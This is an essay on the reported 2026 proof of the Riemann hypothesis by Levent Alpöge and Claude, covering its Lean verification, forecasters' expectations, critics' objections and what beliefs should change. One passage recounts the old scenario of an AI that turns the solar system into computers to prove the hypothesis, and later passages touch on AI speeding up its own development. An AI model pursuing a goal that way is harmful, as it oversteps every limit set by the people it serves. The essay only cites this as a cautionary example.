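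A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof met all four conditions. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false one. Because Buzzard had written his questions in advance, mathematicians didn't have to agree on a standard while arguing about the result.

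On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed every check.

### What forecasters expected

Very few people expected a proof in 2026.

| When | Who | Forecast for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 21 forecasters on Metaculus | December 2059 |
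| July 2026 | Forecasters on Metaculus | The 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao, a leading mathematician | Perhaps 2050, with AI's help |
| November 2026, just before the proof | Forecasters on Metaculus | 2035 |

The 2059 forecast comes from a Metaculus question about all the unsolved Millennium problems, so it isn't strictly comparable with the site's later figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many Metaculus users rarely revise their forecasts. He thinks the real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, but well after 2026.

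If the chance of a proof were the same every year and added up to 50% over nine years, it would be about 7% a year, and less than 1% for the last six weeks of 2026. According to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Claude did worse, giving 0.05% for a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

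Time passing without a proof should, by itself, push a forecast slightly later. The Metaculus date instead moved years earlier within a few months, presumably because AI was solving other problems. By the conservation of expected evidence, forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A series of revisions in one direction suggests that they underreacted each time, although a run of real surprises would look the same.

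They had some reasons for caution. In August an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic reported that it found a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said then that the problem was no closer to being solved. But in October OpenAI released an AI proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from where Riemann said they were. At a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether a full proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

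In September 2025, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström said that if anything happened with the Riemann hypothesis in the near term, he believed AI would be involved. He quotes the exchange in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026). He was right, but he had not said how likely a near-term proof was.

### Who had named the problem

Yudkowsky responded to the proof by writing that it was the one mathematical result "named, in advance, as the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and that people had been naming it for three decades. By contrast, when OpenAI released hundreds of solutions at once in October, outsiders couldn't tell whether AI had become good at hard mathematics in general or had found the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis largely avoids this doubt because people chose it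 before anyone knew what AI could solve.

At least two people had named an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign in advance. In October 2024 a journalist asked mathematicians at a Harvard workshop whether they cared if a human or an AI solved the problem. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". Scientific American printed the remark in May 2026, six months before the proof. The other person was Yudkowsky. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to a December 2024 post in which he treated a proof as a dangerous threshold.

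The older examples use the Riemann hypothesis as a harmless-sounding goal that an AI pursues without limit, and they don't present a proof as a sign that AI has become dangerous. Any sufficiently hard problem would work as well. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, possibly due to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computers to do so. Nick Bostrom used a similar story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

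People can also remember predictions that nobody made. Häggström writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that he had meant to cite a 2019 post by Scott Alexander as another early example. When he looked it up, he found that Alexander's example was P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

Other people had mentioned the hypothesis as something AI would not do soon. In July 2025, after AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote in a comment, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that an AI proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Litt was talking about what people could foresee at the time, so the proof doesn't show he was wrong.

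Yudkowsky was therefore right that people had named the problem in advance, but these statements do not support his claim about three decades. The journalist had mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as a familiar open problem. Sutherland did not choose it as a measure of danger, and his answer sounds at least partly like a joke.

Sutherland's remark also depends on an auxiliary assumption, that only an alarmingly powerful AI could prove the hypothesis. Given the proof, either such an AI exists or the assumption was false. The designers of the Winograd challenge faced the same choice when programs passed their test. After the proof, someone suggested online that the problem must have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, whom Häggström quotes, accepted this but replied that finding much better AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too. That is a fair answer to anyone reassured by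 the suggestion, but it doesn't show that AI research is easier than expected.

Within a day of the announcement, Sutherland had compiled the code himself and called the result "an historic moment".

### Marcus's conditions

Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), but argued that people were reading too much into it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. He and Claude relied on Lean and Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics written by hundreds or thousands of people. Medicine and business have nothing like it, so Marcus doubts the success will carry over.

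He had set the condition about human help almost two years earlier, in his December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, which required great discoveries made with little or no human involvement. He therefore did not invent it to dismiss the proof. Alpöge's account partly supports him. Alpöge says he brought himself and Claude to the right setting for the proof, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

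Marcus goes further and says that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. The failed attempt in August is some evidence for this, though it involved an earlier version of Claude. But Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. AI can therefore solve some notable problems without months of expert guidance. Someone could test Marcus's claim by giving only the statement of the hypothesis to the model that Alpöge used, with no access to the proof or anything written since.

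His point about verification is also old. He cites a 2024 prediction that checkable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. The title of Marcus's *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (July 2024) already reflected his view that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic tools, such as Lean.

But according to Häggström, in September 2024 he told an OpenAI employee that it was "misleading" to suggest AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. If he meant that the goal was unrealistic, the proof counts against him. His November post doesn't mention the exchange.

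Marcus also wrote that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and that, as far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques. The page count came from Alpöge, who admitted the next day that it was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge's announcement did describe a new technique. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, but one step of that proof has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested replacing that step with a chain of about √X "theta lifts", a known construction, to study primes up to X. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

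Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little progress in other areas. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose language model that also writes software. The comparison suits Lean better, because Lean is useful only where people can state a problem formally.

### Proofs that people can understand

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to calling the code a proof in the full sense. They say mathematicians have needed proofs to be intelligible and shareable, because someone who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone else's word for it. A reader who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because 17 million lines of code passed Lean's check has to trust the software and the people who ran it.

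The idea behind what the magazine's introduction calls a "radical new definition" predates the news. In a 2021 article, "Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics", Silvia De Toffoli proposed a notion of proof suited to human agents that could not be reduced to deduction from axioms. Some mathematicians had also said they wanted to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that he would be "superexcited" by a proof from an alien, God or AI, "provided I could understand" it.

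De Toffoli and Duede's criterion is therefore older than the result, but it concerns what mathematicians should want from a proof rather than what AI can do. Someone can accept the criterion and still agree that Alpöge and Claude established that the hypothesis is true. If mathematicians came to understand the proof next year, the code would then lead to a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense, but the model's contribution would stay the same.

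Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has used several AI models to write a 265-page guide to the proof, but the argument still rests on thirteen statements that the guide does not prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Human experts had already worked out the ideas in the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by mid-October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). AI can therefore produce proofs that people come to understand, even if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis remains obscure.

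Criteria fixed in advance can also fail to cover what happens. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis since 2000. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that in early December 2026 the institute had not decided whether to pay, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

### Solving problems and posing them

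Less than a week after the news, a fellow researcher told Häggström that no AI had come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis because AI was incapable of genuine creativity. Häggström called this moving the goalposts. He added that AI could hardly meet the new standard yet, because a question becomes prestigious only after mathematicians have spent years on it, and AI had been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

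Häggström's account doesn't show whether this researcher moved the goalposts, because it leaves out what he used to say. The idea is older than the proof, though. In July 2026 Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) described the reaction at Buzzard's department in London. Four months before the Riemann proof, after an earlier AI success, Buzzard said that people had tried to get machines to ask questions and that the results were "either boring or obviously true or obviously false", according to Red Sky Alliance's *Solving an Old Math Problem*.

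Buzzard's version is much easier to test. Mathematicians could read new questions from AI models and from people, without knowing the source, and choose the ones they would like to work on. If they chose the AI's questions as often as the people's, Buzzard's description would no longer be true. The same result should make Häggström's colleague less confident, unless he insists on a question that has already become famous.

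### The parrots joke

Aaronson, a computer scientist, titled his post on the proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". Many readers missed the irony and scolded him for using a demeaning term for models that had just proved the hypothesis, so he added a note explaining the joke.

The joke is fair to one part of the 2021 description, that a model haphazardly stitches together wording it has seen. Claude could not have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had published one. (Alessandro Masullo had shared a draft of a different argument with a few mathematicians, but by his own account it was far from ready.) Lean could not have turned haphazard text into a proof either, because it only rejects invalid steps and doesn't check whether a valid step helps to prove the theorem. If a proof took only 100 decisions, with ten valid options each,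 a blind search would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes. Alpöge's guidance narrowed the search, but by his account many of the surprising ideas near the end were Claude's.

The proof bears much less on the claim that a model has no communicative intent, because we can check that Claude's 17 million lines are valid without settling whether it meant anything by them. The 2021 paper also named no mathematical result that would refute its description, so Bender breaks no commitment by keeping that description. But she does need to explain what "haphazardly" still means for a system that can produce such a proof.

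### Which beliefs the proof should change

The proof should greatly strengthen the belief that AI can contribute original ideas to the hardest mathematics. Two common ways to explain away a high score don't apply here, because there was no answer to leak into the training data and the checkers could not give credit for a doubtful argument. The proof is weaker evidence that AI can do such work alone, because a mathematician and a model produced it together. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that people will remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. He may be right about mathematics in 2026 as a whole, but a joint proof can't show that the model has overtaken mathematicians.

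A proof gives forecasters more to revise. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that AI mathematics was advancing fast. They gave a proof in 2026 a probability of 10% if it was, and 0.5% if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.005 = 20, so a proof that year raises their odds on fast progress from 0.25 to 5, which is a probability of 83%. They should then expect similar problems to be solved sooner than they had forecast, even if they had never regarded the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign.

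People can also update too much on such a result. After the proof, the price on a prediction market implied a chance of more than 50% that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. To justify that change, the Riemann proof would have to be at least 19 times more probable if P versus NP is settled by then than if it isn't. Mowshowitz considers the new price an overreaction, but he also thinks 5% was too low. If the right figure beforehand was 15%, a ratio of about 6 would be enough.

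Yudkowsky and Marcus agree about more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and Marcus expects them to help mainly where people can verify the answer. They differ over which tasks qualify. Yudkowsky includes research that makes AI better at making AI, and if he is right, progress in mathematics could soon speed up progress in AI. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, which supports him, but such a test takes far more resources than checking a line of Lean. Deciding which experiments are worth running may also take judgement that is hard to check. A clear test would be whether AI, working from a general goal, finds training methods that save as much computing power as the best human ideas of recent years.

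Snider accepts that AI may soon speed up its own development but sees no reason to think catastrophe is more likely. He thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world. A proof is evidence of a model's abilities, but it is hardly any evidence of how the model would act with more power. But someone who already thinks a very capable AI would probably be dangerous has a reason to expect the danger sooner.

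If the belief that models lack understanding follows from a definition, the result should barely affect it. Someone who claims instead that models only use shortcuts should become less confident, at least about mathematics, because it is hard to see what shortcut would lead to a valid proof of an open problem. Researchers would still have to look inside the model to find out how it represented the mathematics.

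The proof is weak evidence about how well AI can do work that nobody can check automatically, such as writing a good obituary or planning a wedding. Marcus and many optimists all expected AI to advance faster in mathematics than in such work, so the proof does little to show who is right. Slow progress on such work over the next year, while mathematics kept advancing, would support Marcus. If AI improved nearly as fast at both, he would have to give up the claim that its success depends on formal verification.
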